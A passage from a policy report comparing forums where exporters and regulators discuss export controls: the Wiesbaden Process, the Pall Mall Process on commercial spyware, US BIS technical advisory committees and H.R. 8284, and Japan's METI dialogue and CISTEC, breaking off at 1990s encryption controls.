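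In the first session, officials from Germany, India, Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States described their licensing procedures and recent changes in their laws. Companies could question them about how long applications took and how often control lists changed. Companies then spoke about their own needs. They wanted predictability most, since an exporter can lose an order if its licence is late. They also suggested that large firms partner with smaller ones and teach them how to comply.

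Three panels followed, and each led to a paper. The first paper lists the elements of a good internal compliance programme under seven headings, from leadership to audits. Its advice, such as appointing a chief export control officer, is sound and close to what METI tells Japanese firms, but the paper mentions red flags without describing any. The licensing rules of a dozen countries differ too much for a joint paper to say which documents a firm must keep or for how long, so it recommends that the firm "define" both. A newcomer could use the list as a table of contents for its own manual, but an experienced exporter such as Siemens would have learned little from it.

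The second paper sets out what industry wants from governments. Companies asked for consolidated sanctions lists in several languages and for fewer undefined terms, since a firm that misreads a term risks a penalty. They wanted governments to test new rules with industry before bringing them into force and to treat fines as a last resort. They also suggested that officials "praise industry for accomplishments once in a while". Some requests concern how to follow the law, but others, such as common certification of suppliers and harmonised control lists, would require governments to change it. Participants evidently discussed both subjects together, and it would have been artificial to stop an exporter from mentioning that two countries' lists contradict each other.

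The third paper lists problems that remained unsolved. Banks complained that they see payments but never the goods. Companies said they lacked guidance on technology that moves without a shipment, for instance through a subsidiary's access to the company intranet or through cloud servers in another country. The paper also mentions 3D printing, drones and synthetic biology. Participants suggested that the 1540 Committee could advise governments on the most important of these.

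In March 2016 Harald Braun, Germany's ambassador to the UN, sent the report and the three papers to the President of the Security Council. The Council issued them on 17 March as document S/2016/247. They were Germany's contribution to the 1540 Committee's comprehensive review that year, which assessed how far states had carried out the resolution. A concern raised by a freight forwarder in Wiesbaden could therefore reach the Security Council in about four months. Circulation brought the papers to the attention of some diplomats, but it did not mean that the Council agreed with them, and it did not change exporters' obligations.

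### Does industry write or listen?

Germany compiled the three papers "under our responsibility", in the words of the letter. Companies supplied much of the material, particularly for the second paper, but German officials decided what to include and were responsible for the result. The UN Security Council document mentions no vote on the text and no signature by any company.

In 2012 the industry associations asked that industry be "not reduced to a taker but rather considered a partner", and the complaint that outreach runs in one direction still has some force. Officials convene the conferences and write up the results. When seven governments gave overviews of their export controls in 2023, the 1540 Committee note described industry representatives as having been "informed about the state of play".

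The organisers reply that they intended a "two-way communication channel" from the start. In Germany's 2022 paper they describe their approach as consultative and concede that regulators want a high level of security, while industry wants consistent rules that don't hamper business. They also report strong interest in talks by direct competitors, an exchange that does not pass through officials. The 2015 papers also support the reply, since the process sent the Security Council a list of industry's demands, which would be unlikely if communication ran only one way.

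Companies can raise concerns at the Wiesbaden conferences, but the organisers' accounts do not name a rule or licensing practice that any government changed as a result. Requests can also move slowly. In 2012 participants proposed a "network of networks" to stay in touch between meetings, and in 2015 panel members suggested a global compliance network in which companies could consult each other and national regulators. Germany recommended setting up such a network in 2022, but the note on the 2023 conference does not mention one. The organisers point out that small firms lack the staff and money to take part, and suggest working through trade associations and chambers of commerce. This is sensible, but the first conference already reached small firms in roughly this way in 2012.

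Even when a regulator later met a request, the forum may not have been the reason. Companies in Wiesbaden said in November 2015 that they lacked guidance on cloud storage, and in June 2016 BIS adopted its rule that properly encrypted storage abroad is not an export. But BIS had proposed that rule in June 2015, five months before the conference. A forum could answer the criticism that it is one-way by publishing a list of the requests it received and what each government did about them. The list would sometimes be embarrassing, but it would be inexpensive to produce.

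### The Pall Mall Process and its Code for States

Many customers for commercial hacking tools are governments, so terrorists are not the main worry in this trade. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a UK intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such tools. Diplomats call them "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that covers spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire. Police forces use them against organised crime, and some governments have used them against journalists and political opponents. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list already includes some intrusion software, but requiring a licence helps only if the licensing state is willing to refuse one.

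Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process at Lancaster House in London on 6 February 2024. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups took part and issued a declaration on the need for international action, reproduced in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025). Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta signed up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) notes that the controversial spyware sellers did not attend. The meeting therefore lacked the companies whose conduct it hoped to change. Apple and Google make the phones and operating systems that spyware attacks, so their interests are largely opposed to those of its sellers.

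After a consultation in the autumn of 2024, the second conference, in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025, produced a Code of Practice for States. Twenty-seven countries have signed it. The Code is voluntary and is addressed to governments, but several of its practices would affect companies through export licensing and public purchasing. According to the text in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), a government should:

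- license an export only to a specific end user and for a defined lawful purpose, and weigh the risk of internal repression;
- review its published guidance so that exporters can see what the law requires and what happens if they ignore it;
- consider barring irresponsible vendors from government contracts;
- consider "know your customer" and "know your vendor" requirements for companies that sell to it.

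The Pall Mall Process's Code of Practice for States is cautiously worded. Many of its practices begin with "exploring opportunities", a phrase that does not require governments to write any rules. The Code also does not cover hacking tools that governments develop for themselves.

### The guidelines for industry

The next step was a text for the companies, on which Britain and France consulted from 20 November to 22 December 2025. The consultation was private, and participants had to register before receiving the questionnaire. The invitation went beyond spyware vendors, and the trade association techUK (2025) passed it on to vulnerability researchers and exploit developers. The UK government's notice, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025), warned that replying would not make a respondent a member of the process or guarantee further involvement.

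Panagiotopoulos learned from diplomatic sources that the organisers received 68 responses, 27 of them from private companies in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Respondents stressed customer vetting, supplier checks and openness about who ultimately owns a business. The organisers' summary also acknowledged that companies applied these safeguards unevenly, depending on size, maturity and commitment.

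Governments adopted the finished guidelines on 11 November 2026, at the third conference. Representatives of 43 countries attended, but only 14 endorsed the text. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, a Greek news report, lists them as Austria, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Greece, which has had a serious spyware scandal, did not endorse it. Martin counts 15 signatories of the state code that did not endorse the guidelines, and finds no clear reason why.

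The guidelines have four pillars: compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). They apply to developers, resellers, brokers and investors. They might work as follows if a reseller asks a company for a tool that copies messages from a locked phone and says it is buying for a foreign police force. The company should find out who owns the reseller, check that the police force is the real customer, and assess the risk that officers will use the tool against journalists. The contract should forbid passing the tool on without approval. After delivery, the company should keep monitoring who has access to the tool, and should stop sales and support if serious misuse becomes a credible risk.

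The first half of this is ordinary export compliance, but the second half extends the seller's responsibility for as long as the customer uses the product. A company that runs its tool on its own servers could cut off a customer's access in minutes, while one that has delivered a complete copy can only withhold updates and support. In both cases, the seller itself judges whether the risk is credible, and it loses the customer if it decides that it is.

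Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, and none has signed them, because only governments could endorse the text. Martin reports that any pressure should come from governments in their two other roles, as buyers of the tools and as licensing authorities. The French foreign ministry insisted that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code", since a government that gives its word in front of its peers has made a commitment. That reasoning fairly describes the position of the 14 governments, but it is less clear why it would influence a spyware seller that made no commitment.

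Industry was one of several parties whose views shaped the text. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Starks that it reflected the "often contradicting views" of states, industry, academics, ethical hackers and civil society. Her side had wanted mandatory technical kill switches, more transparency and stricter due diligence. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought an early emphasis on national security and proliferation had given way to a better balance with human rights. It is hard to tell from the outside which sentences industry won or lost.

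Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objects to the Pall Mall Process itself, arguing that rules for responsible spyware accept and even encourage its use. Participants have also complained that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries. The best answer to Ní Aoláin is probably that governments were buying these tools anyway and would not have agreed to a ban. The complaint about Britain and France is harder to answer, and it may help explain why so few governments endorsed the guidelines.

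### Two ways of choosing who attends

The Wiesbaden Process includes a wide range of states. Officials from China, India, Brazil and the United States all attended in 2023, which was possible because resolution 1540 already binds them all and no one at the meeting has to agree to anything new. The founders of the Pall Mall Process preferred a small group of like-minded states and a narrow problem. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs defends this approach on the ground that earlier, larger cyber initiatives "brought few results". The founders wanted the group to include countries that host spyware vendors and countries where serious abuses had occurred.

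The two kinds of membership produce different texts. Wiesbaden's papers list points that participants raised, and nobody has to defend them afterwards. Pall Mall's texts are negotiated, so they are vaguer in places, but a campaigner can ask the Italian or Japanese government to explain any sale it licensed that the guidelines discourage. Pall Mall governments also have leverage that Wiesbaden's mostly lack, because they are important customers of the industry. A vendor that would ignore advice might change its procedures to keep a contract.

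Wiesbaden is the clearer example of a forum for working out how to follow existing controls, because officials and companies have met there repeatedly to discuss laws already in force. Pall Mall has so far spent most of its time writing new standards, but that may be changing, because the next item on its agenda is how to carry out the state code and the industry guidelines. At the November meeting, participants also discussed how AI would affect the process. The state code had already warned that AI was likely to make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to monitor.

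Follow-up is weak in both the Wiesbaden Process and the Pall Mall Process. A Wiesbaden conference feeds into the next one and sometimes into the 1540 Committee's work, but nobody checks later whether a company has, for example, appointed a chief export control officer. According to Pytlak, countries in the Pall Mall Process are taking steps at home, but there is no clear way to track them and no reporting mechanism.

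### Whether companies behave differently

There is no good evidence that either process has changed how companies behave. The German and UN accounts of Wiesbaden record attendance, lively discussion and satisfied participants, but they do not compare any firm's procedures before and after a conference. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because a company that sends someone to Wiesbaden probably cares about compliance already. The firms most likely to make a harmful sale have never heard of resolution 1540, and the process reaches them only through industry association newsletters, if at all.

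There is some discouraging evidence about how states have acted under the Pall Mall Process. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), an annual review by a group of technology companies, cites a Ukrainian study that found little sign that any signatory of the code for states had changed its handling of hacking tools. Spyware companies were still present or had technical infrastructure in seven signatory states, including the United States, France, Germany and Italy. However, a vendor's presence is a poor test because the code allows responsible sales. Paulus observes, more favourably, that drafting the code started new debates inside governments. These debates could lead to stricter licensing, though more would have to happen before a government refused a sale.

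The industry guidelines were only weeks old at the end of 2026, too new to judge by results, but there are reasons to doubt that they will reach the worst part of the market. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes an Atlantic Council study of the brokers and resellers who arrange many of the sales. The spyware vendor Quadream set up one reseller, InReach Technologies, in 2017 to promote its product outside Israel and avoid EU export controls. Experts told the researchers that, for individuals and small shops, high profits "can overshadow any nonbinding due diligence advice". The guidelines cover intermediaries, but they are voluntary, and a company set up to avoid export controls is unlikely to follow them.

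Ordinary vendors might respond, particularly those that want government contracts. The consultation gave the organisers a rough baseline for measuring this, because it recorded which safeguards 27 companies claimed to have in late 2025. The organisers could ask the same companies the same questions in two years, although the answers would still be self-reported. Licensing offices could check some answers against their files, which should show whether applicants now name the real end user more often and whether any vendor has reported misuse by a customer.

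## National forums: advisory committees in the United States and dialogue in Japan

A national forum can give more precise advice than an international one, because the companies in it answer to the same regulator and can question it directly. The US Commerce Department has run such forums for more than fifty years. It chartered a committee on machine tools in 1973, according to an old charter on the website of its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It kept renewing the committee because numerically controlled tools were hard to evaluate without advice on how they worked, how customers used them and which foreign firms sold them. In Japan, by contrast, officials talk privately with a single company before it exports certain technology, and an industry-supported centre writes much of the practical guidance for everyone else.

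### How industry can get a committee

The US technical advisory committees advise the Commerce Department on which products to control and how to administer the controls. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730*, any producer of goods, software or technology that the government controls, or is considering controlling, for national security reasons may ask the Secretary of Commerce to set up a committee. A trade association may ask on behalf of its members. The supplement still cites the Export Administration Act of 1979, although Congress replaced most of that act with the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

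Commerce considers whether the products are hard to evaluate, for example because officials do not know whether foreign firms sell equivalents. It also considers whether a substantial segment of the industry wants the committee. Any of the following is generally enough:

- at least 30% of US producers ask for it;
- three or more producers ask for it, and together they account for at least 30% of US production by value;
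- at least 20% of producers ask for it, and they account for at least 20% of production by value.

If the request succeeds on both points, the regulation commits BIS to establishing the committee and using it. This gives American industry a way to insist on a hearing, which companies at Wiesbaden never had. Three large AI developers could probably meet the 30% test together if the government controlled their models or was considering doing so. It is less clear how BIS would measure the annual production of a company that trains one model and sells access to millions of people.

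BIS then invites nominations, and Commerce chooses among those available, trying to balance large and small firms, regions and product lines. Other interested agencies supply government members. The members elect their chair. According to BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*, the Secretary of Commerce appoints members, who are unpaid, must be US citizens and must keep the committee's internal deliberations strictly confidential. Each committee is supposed to meet about four times a year.

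An industry member can serve at most four years in a row and loses the seat after missing four consecutive meetings. The time limit stops one firm's representative from staying on indefinitely, but it also removes people about when they have learned how the process works.

A federal employee must attend every meeting, approves the agenda and can end the meeting at any time. Before a committee first meets, its charter must go to the congressional committees that oversee Commerce. The charter lapses after two years unless the department renews it. BIS must normally announce each meeting at least 20 days ahead. Anyone may submit a written statement, or speak in the open session if there is time.

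The split between open and closed sessions comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. According to the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*, the law is meant to let the public know about and take part in meetings where agencies collect outside advice. Meetings are open by default, but an agency can close all or part of one for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. Export-control committees have used the open session for officials' updates, industry presentations and questions, and the closed session for draft rules and companies' confidential data.

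### From a committee discussion to a change in the control list

Suppose an engineer on the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee finds that a BIS control aimed at fast data-centre processors also covers a chip her company makes for ordinary network switches. She raises the problem in closed session because explaining it requires describing a product her company has not announced. Other members check whether the same wording affects their chips and whether foreign firms already sell something similar. They might propose a higher threshold or an exclusion for chips with limited memory. A member from the Defense Department might object that a buyer could connect many of the excluded chips to get the same computing power.

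Under the committee's charter (BIS, 2025), any recommendation the members agree on goes through the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The committee has no further control, and BIS can reject or alter the advice. BIS staff review the proposal and consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If the entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the United States would normally take the change there, where specialists from other governments examine it and any member state can block it. BIS can amend a purely American entry much faster. In either case, the change takes legal effect only when BIS publishes a rule that rewrites the entry.

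Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee helps identify them. When the government wants to control one of these technologies under the Act, it must give public notice, take comments, and propose the control to the relevant multilateral regime.

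Outsiders can follow these later stages in published documents, but not the earlier ones. They cannot tell from a finished rule which of its thresholds a chip company's engineer suggested, and the committee members who know have promised to keep that confidential.

### The committees closest to AI

The Information Systems committee covers electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security (categories 3 to 5 of the Commerce Control List), including the chips and servers used to train AI models. According to BIS's page *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)*, the committee advises on technical specifications, what is available from foreign suppliers, and revisions of the US and multilateral lists. In August 2026, the page had "Coming soon" in place of the members' names.

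It is doubtful whether the Information Systems committee is still active. BIS renewed its charter in June 2025, which would normally keep it in existence until mid-2027, and the Commerce Department's list of advisory committees still included it in September 2026. But BIS's page *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*, which described six committees in May, showed only two by 23 November, Emerging Technology and a new one called Deregulation and Simplification. The Information Systems committee may still formally exist but not meet.

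The Regulations and Procedures committee also disappeared from the page. It advised on how to implement the export regulations, and was closer than any other US committee to an implementation forum as defined earlier. According to BIS, its members included trade-compliance specialists from Apple, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the chipmaker Renesas, and an official from Sandia National Laboratories. People in these roles would know if a rule was unworkable. The new Deregulation and Simplification committee may take over some of this work, since its tasks include supporting compliance. However, its purpose is to advise on changing the regulations, so it is poorly suited to questions about rules that BIS intends to keep.

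The Emerging Technology committee is thus the only listed one explicitly concerned with AI. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, signed and filed in August 2026, includes AI among the fields in which members should have expertise. The committee is to identify important technologies five or ten years ahead and project their effects on national security and the economy. Under the previous charter, BIS also asked it about revisions to the control list, the issuing of regulations and the effect of export rules on research. The new charter does not mention these subjects separately. The committee thus deals mostly with what the government should control in future, and would be of little help to a company that wants to know how to follow a current rule.

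In March 2026, the most recent membership list of BIS's Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC) had ten people on it, none of them from a large AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Four worked for other companies (Qualcomm, Applied Materials, Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics), five for universities, and one was both a professor and a company's chief technology officer. Three of the academics were computer scientists, so the committee had some knowledge of AI, but probably no member had daily experience of deciding which foreign customers may use a powerful model.

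The list predates the August charter, which allows up to 50 members, so a developer may have joined since. The charter also requires every member to hold or obtain a top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence, or the Energy Department's equivalent. This makes joining easier for Lockheed Martin, which has many employees with such clearances, than for a young AI company with an international staff, which is likely to have few. Members awaiting clearance can take part only in work their current status allows.

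The committee has very little staff. BIS estimates that it costs $27,498 a year, including staff time equal to 0.3 of a full-time employee, and members pay their own travel costs. The Information Systems committee's June 2025 charter lists a cost of $53,182 and the same amount of staff time. These resources may be enough to organise four meetings, but not to draft guidance and revise it whenever the rules change.

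### What the Emerging Technology committee may keep from the public

When Congress created this committee in 2018, it exempted the committee from much of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The August charter repeats the exemptions but identifies some only by section number, including the exemption from holding public meetings. The table lists the duties that the exemptions remove and two that remain.

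| Ordinary duty of a federal advisory committee | Does it apply to the Emerging Technology committee? |
|---|---|
| Hold meetings in public | No |
| Let interested people attend, speak or file statements | No |
| Make minutes, reports and working papers available | No |
| Supply copies of transcripts | No |
| File reports with the Library of Congress | No |
| End after two years unless renewed | No, although the charter itself needs renewal every two years |
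| Announce meetings in the Federal Register | Yes |
| Keep detailed minutes | Yes |

The committee therefore has to record its members' discussions but does not have to make the record public. The charter also requires each member to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering non-public information and to add a disclaimer when mentioning the committee in a public statement. The chair still has to prepare an annual report summarising the committee's work and recommendations.

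BIS has not made full use of these exemptions. For the meeting on 2 June 2026, it announced an open session from 9:00 to 9:15 a.m. and a closed session from 9:30 a.m. until as late as 4:00 p.m. It justified the closed session on the ordinary grounds that members might discuss trade secrets and that early disclosure could frustrate a planned government action. People outside the committee could send written material and ask BIS to keep it confidential and use it only in the closed session. A small firm could report a sensitive problem this way, though it would have no way of knowing whether anyone discussed it.

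### The public sessions of 2025

The exemptions in the 2018 Act cover only the Emerging Technology committee. The other committees traditionally held open sessions that could last for hours, which mattered to exporters because they could hear officials explain a rule and ask them questions. In 2025 BIS largely ended this practice. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* reported that BIS planned to limit most public sessions to 15 minutes, hold them online only, and require officials to get senior approval before giving updates. At five consecutive meetings, the public part had lasted less than a minute and callers could not unmute themselves. At the Regulations and Procedures committee's meeting on 9 September, it lasted 36 seconds.

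Industry observers noticed the change after that committee's June meeting, where a BIS employee said the agency was working on a rule about subsidiaries of listed companies. The remark alarmed exporters, and BIS issued the rule in September as the Affiliates Rule. BIS had already been reducing its contact with companies. In March, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the agency, had told staff to limit such conversations.

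Matthew Borman, who left BIS in 2025 after more than three decades, said that apart from comments on rules there was "no other set mechanism" for this kind of dialogue. Another former official recalled two freight forwarders who dialled in and made useful recommendations that the committee's members might not have thought of. Several former officials doubted that muting the public complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, since BIS had stated in its meeting notices that the public could present oral statements.

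Felice Laird, a compliance consultant who had often spoken at the meetings, was less sure that the meetings had achieved much. Senior officials seldom attended, and it was unclear whether BIS acted on what it heard. In June 2025 she had urged BIS to either replace the AI Diffusion Rule or formally revoke it, because semiconductor companies did not know what was required of them. She received no reply, and BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Laird said she could accept more closed sessions if decision-makers attended, but she did not expect them to.

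BIS cancelled all seven committee meetings scheduled after 10 September 2025, according to its calendar. The government shutdown that October and November helps explain six of the cancellations, but the seventh, a Regulations and Procedures meeting, was scheduled for 9 December, after the shutdown had ended. On 30 September the government also ended the President's Export Council and its subcommittee on export administration. The council had been an important venue for industry advice, and in the 1990s it had a separate subcommittee on encryption.

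Law firms noticed the effect on their clients. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Timura and Toussaint (2026) wrote that BIS had curtailed communication between its staff and industry and had lost many of its longest-serving experts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also found less public engagement than usual, partly because of staff turnover and the shutdown. BIS became more active in the second half of 2026 without obviously reviving the committees. On 23 November, its page listed no upcoming committee meetings. Four days earlier, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) had taken effect, leaving exporters with a complicated new set of customer checks to understand.

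### Do members write the rules for themselves?

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told his colleagues in April 2026 that the advisory boards had for too long been "made up solely of industry voices" (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). Industry members can have a conflict of interest. An engineer who helps set a performance threshold knows which of her employer's products fall just above it, and she can recommend a slightly higher number that would exempt them and give a credible technical reason for it.

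The committees' legal design makes this possible. Under the August charter, members from outside government serve "in a representative capacity", which means they speak for a part of industry or research. The stricter conflict-of-interest rules for experts who serve as special government employees do not apply to them. They also hear about possible changes before their competitors do. A company that learns of a coming restriction several months early can redesign a product or hurry a shipment, even if its representative has no influence on the rule and never obviously breaks the confidentiality agreement.

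But McCaul's description is wrong for at least one committee, since half of the Emerging Technology committee's members in March 2026 worked only for universities. It fits the Regulations and Procedures committee better, although Sandia is a government laboratory. Companies on the same committee also want different things. Qualcomm designs chips and Applied Materials sells machines that make them, so one might lose a large market to a restriction that hardly affects the other. BIS has also asked members for ways to expand controls as well as relax them. The announcement of the June 2026 meeting encouraged participants to identify emerging technologies that "are not currently controlled, but should be".

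Membership does not seem to lead to leniency either. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed with BIS to pay about $252 million, the maximum the law allowed, over unlicensed re-exports of chipmaking equipment, and a month later one of its vice presidents was on the Emerging Technology list. This is only modest evidence, because a company could be unpopular with enforcement staff and still influence the engineers who write thresholds.

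Researchers could settle whether members captured the rules by comparing past recommendations with the rules that followed. Most of those recommendations are in the records of closed sessions, and without them nobody, including BIS, can show whether members did so.

Even so, there is a good case for closed expert advice. BIS has only about 500 people and needs to know things that no published specification contains, such as how easily a customer could modify a product or when a Chinese competitor will have an equivalent. Companies will not discuss this in front of their rivals' lawyers. Public discussion can also defeat a control before it is issued. After the remark about subsidiaries in June 2025, any company on the Entity List had more than three months to rearrange its ownership or buy what it needed. It is unknown whether any did, but an official could reasonably decide not to take that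 risk again.

BIS could depend less on members by employing more specialists, who would have no company's products to protect. Kessler asked Congress in July 2026 for money to hire "specialized engineers and technical experts", according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). These specialists would still need to talk to companies, since knowledge of chips or AI models goes out of date within a year or two.

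These reasons apply to discussions of future controls, but they are much weaker for advice on following rules that BIS has already published, which usually involves no secrets. Applied Materials' staff, for instance, mistakenly used a test from import law that does not appear in the export regulations. In the Bosch case, BIS found that the company's small compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule on foreign-made items. An open session might not have prevented either firm's mistake, but it could correct such mistakes for everyone listening. BIS restricted the public sessions, which were the most useful to ordinary exporters, while keeping the closed ones, which are the most open to McCaul's objection.

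The restrictions probably did not reduce industry's influence much. Under the regulation on advisory committees, any firm can still discuss export controls with Commerce privately. Timura and Toussaint told exporters that BIS's new leaders might be more open to suggestions "than at any time in a generation", and recommended private engagement as well as formal comments. They also suggested presenting proposed sales as serving the administration's priorities, such as spreading American AI abroad. Private meetings have no charter, balanced membership or minutes, and a large company can arrange one much more easily than a freight forwarder can.

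### What H.R. 8284 would change

McCaul's remedy is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 8284, which he introduced on 15 April 2026. As introduced, it would require eight technical advisory committees, including one on computing, which covers semiconductors and AI, and one on regulations and procedures. Each committee would have to meet at least every 120 days, so BIS could no longer let them lapse by leaving seats empty or failing to call meetings.

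Each committee would have equal numbers of national security experts, industry technical specialists, and academics, all serving three-year terms, so AI developers on the computing committee would share a third of the seats with chip designers, cloud companies, and equipment makers. BIS would have to publish the members' names and the meeting schedule. Minutes would go to two congressional committees within 30 days, and each advisory committee would send Congress and four departments a yearly assessment with recommendations.

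This would make it easier to investigate the charge of self-interest, because congressional staff could compare the minutes with the rules that followed. The public still couldn't, because the bill would not require BIS to publish the minutes and members would remain under nondisclosure agreements. The bill also does not provide for restoring long open sessions, so the regulations committee would meet, but exporters might not get a chance to ask it questions.

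The bill would also limit "is informed" letters, which McCaul calls "shadow regulations" because a company can receive one while its competitor does not. BIS would have to publish the restriction within 60 days of issuing a licence under such a letter, or the letter would lapse. If this worked as intended, companies in an advisory committee could all read and discuss a restriction that BIS had first sent privately to one of them.

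The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to Legilist's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*. In June McCaul tried to attach its provisions to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The same month, Bennet's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (2026) reported a Senate version from Senators Cramer and Kim. In late August the April vote was still the latest action on the House bill, according to the bill-tracking site Modern Action. The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and bills that have not become law by then expire. The committee's nearly unanimous vote suggests that a new Congress might take the idea up again.

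### Japan's dialogue before a technology transfer

In the United States, a company can help write a rule but may hear nothing from BIS about its own plans until it applies for a licence or receives an "is informed" letter. In Japan, companies have had to report certain planned transfers of important technology abroad to METI in advance since 30 December 2024. Officials then discuss the plan with the company, and METI requires a licence application only if it still has concerns.

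The scheme grew out of a report that METI's advisory subcommittee on export controls issued in April 2024. The subcommittee's members were worried that the multilateral lists may not cover some technologies in which Japanese firms are strong. A firm can lose control of such technology through normal business, by licensing a process to a foreign manufacturer or building a plant with a local partner. Requiring a licence for every such deal would delay many harmless ones, but with no requirement at all, METI might learn of a harmful deal only after the partner had the know-how.

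Suppose a Japanese maker of ceramic capacitors, the tiny components that steady the current in nearly all electronics, wants to start production with a partner abroad. It reports the plan before handing over the technology. METI officials might ask who owns the partner, which steps of the process its engineers will see, and what happens to the drawings if the venture fails. The company could respond by keeping the most sensitive step in Japan or restricting access to the recipe for the ceramic powder. If this satisfies METI, the project can go ahead without a licence. Otherwise METI notifies the company that it must apply for one.

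The original list of technologies covered materials, components and precision equipment, such as multilayer ceramic capacitors, carbon fibre, photoresists (light-sensitive chemicals for chipmaking) and electron microscopes. It included no AI models or training methods. METI added technologies in August 2026, so a company should check the current notice before deciding that it has nothing to report.

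Japan's dialogue is closer to a licence negotiation than to an implementation forum, because only one company takes part at a time and the official it meets can impose a licence requirement. Other companies learn from the dialogue only if METI turns its lessons into general guidance.

Dialogue with METI gives a company an answer about its own case, which American exporters found hard to get in 2025. It takes place before the company has committed itself, while contracts are still easy to change. Officials see real business plans, including those of firms that would never volunteer for a committee. Companies have less opportunity to shape rules for a whole industry, though a large firm with experienced lawyers may still get a better result than a small one with an identical plan. The arrangement suits a company that makes a few large transfers and spends months preparing each one. METI could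 not hold such a conversation about every customer or every new version of a product.

### CISTEC and the writing of guidance

Most Japanese exporters never discuss a particular transfer with METI and rely instead on general advice, much of it from the Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC), a non-profit supported by industry membership fees. CISTEC was founded in 1989, two years after a scandal over Toshiba Machine, which had illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The scandal damaged Japan's relations with the United States and convinced large manufacturers that one careless exporter could hurt them all.

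CISTEC's best-known products include parameter sheets, which are forms that turn an entry on the control list into a series of questions about a product. For a machine tool, an engineer would fill in details such as the number of axes and the positioning accuracy, compare them with the legal limits and keep the sheet as a record of the classification. CISTEC also publishes commentaries on the regulations and a model compliance programme, runs training courses and examinations, and sells access to a database of foreign organisations that may pose a risk.

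Specialists from member companies do much of CISTEC's work in committees on particular technologies or legal subjects. When the control list changes, they can identify terms that engineers will misread and raise them with METI. CISTEC can then put the answer into its next handbook or parameter sheet, so that thousands of companies can use the answer to one company's question. METI's dialogue with individual firms lacks this step. The handbooks do not bind METI, and a company that follows one remains responsible for its own classification.

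CISTEC works closely with officials and hosts events with them, including an annual Asian seminar on export controls, but it remains an organisation of and for industry. It also gives governments its views on what the law should be, and has joined other business groups in objecting to parts of China's export-control legislation. The American worry about self-interest therefore applies in Japan too, because the companies that pay for CISTEC's guidance benefit from lenient classifications. This risk is limited somewhat because members who relied on a lenient sheet could be penalised if METI later disagreed with it. They therefore have good reason to want METI's reading of a doubtful term before they use the sheet.

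CISTEC has permanent staff and its own income, so it can keep revising its handbooks when officials change posts or a ministry's priorities change. The American committees depend on an agency that gives each less than a third of one employee's time and can stop calling meetings. The weakness of the Japanese model is that its members come largely from the manufacturers and trading houses that have dealt with export licences for decades. A parameter sheet works well for a product with fixed, measurable properties, but CISTEC would need different specialists, and perhaps a different kind of document, to advise a company that sells access to software.

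## How software firms differ from manufacturers

A form like CISTEC's parameter sheet soon goes out of date when the product is software, which is one reason to doubt that software firms would benefit much from an implementation forum. But these firms have dealt with export controls before, and their objections helped persuade the United States to rewrite its controls on encryption in the 1990s and on hacking tools in the 2010s. Both disputes left a public record of what companies told officials and when.

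### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the United States controlled most encryption products as weapons. The President then transferred control of the non-military ones to the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, and eased the rules for products that went to financial institutions or had "key recovery". Key recovery lets someone other than the user obtain the key, and law-enforcement agencies wanted it to read criminals' messages. A firm that wanted to export products with 56-bit keys but no key recovery had to submit a business plan for developing products that had it.

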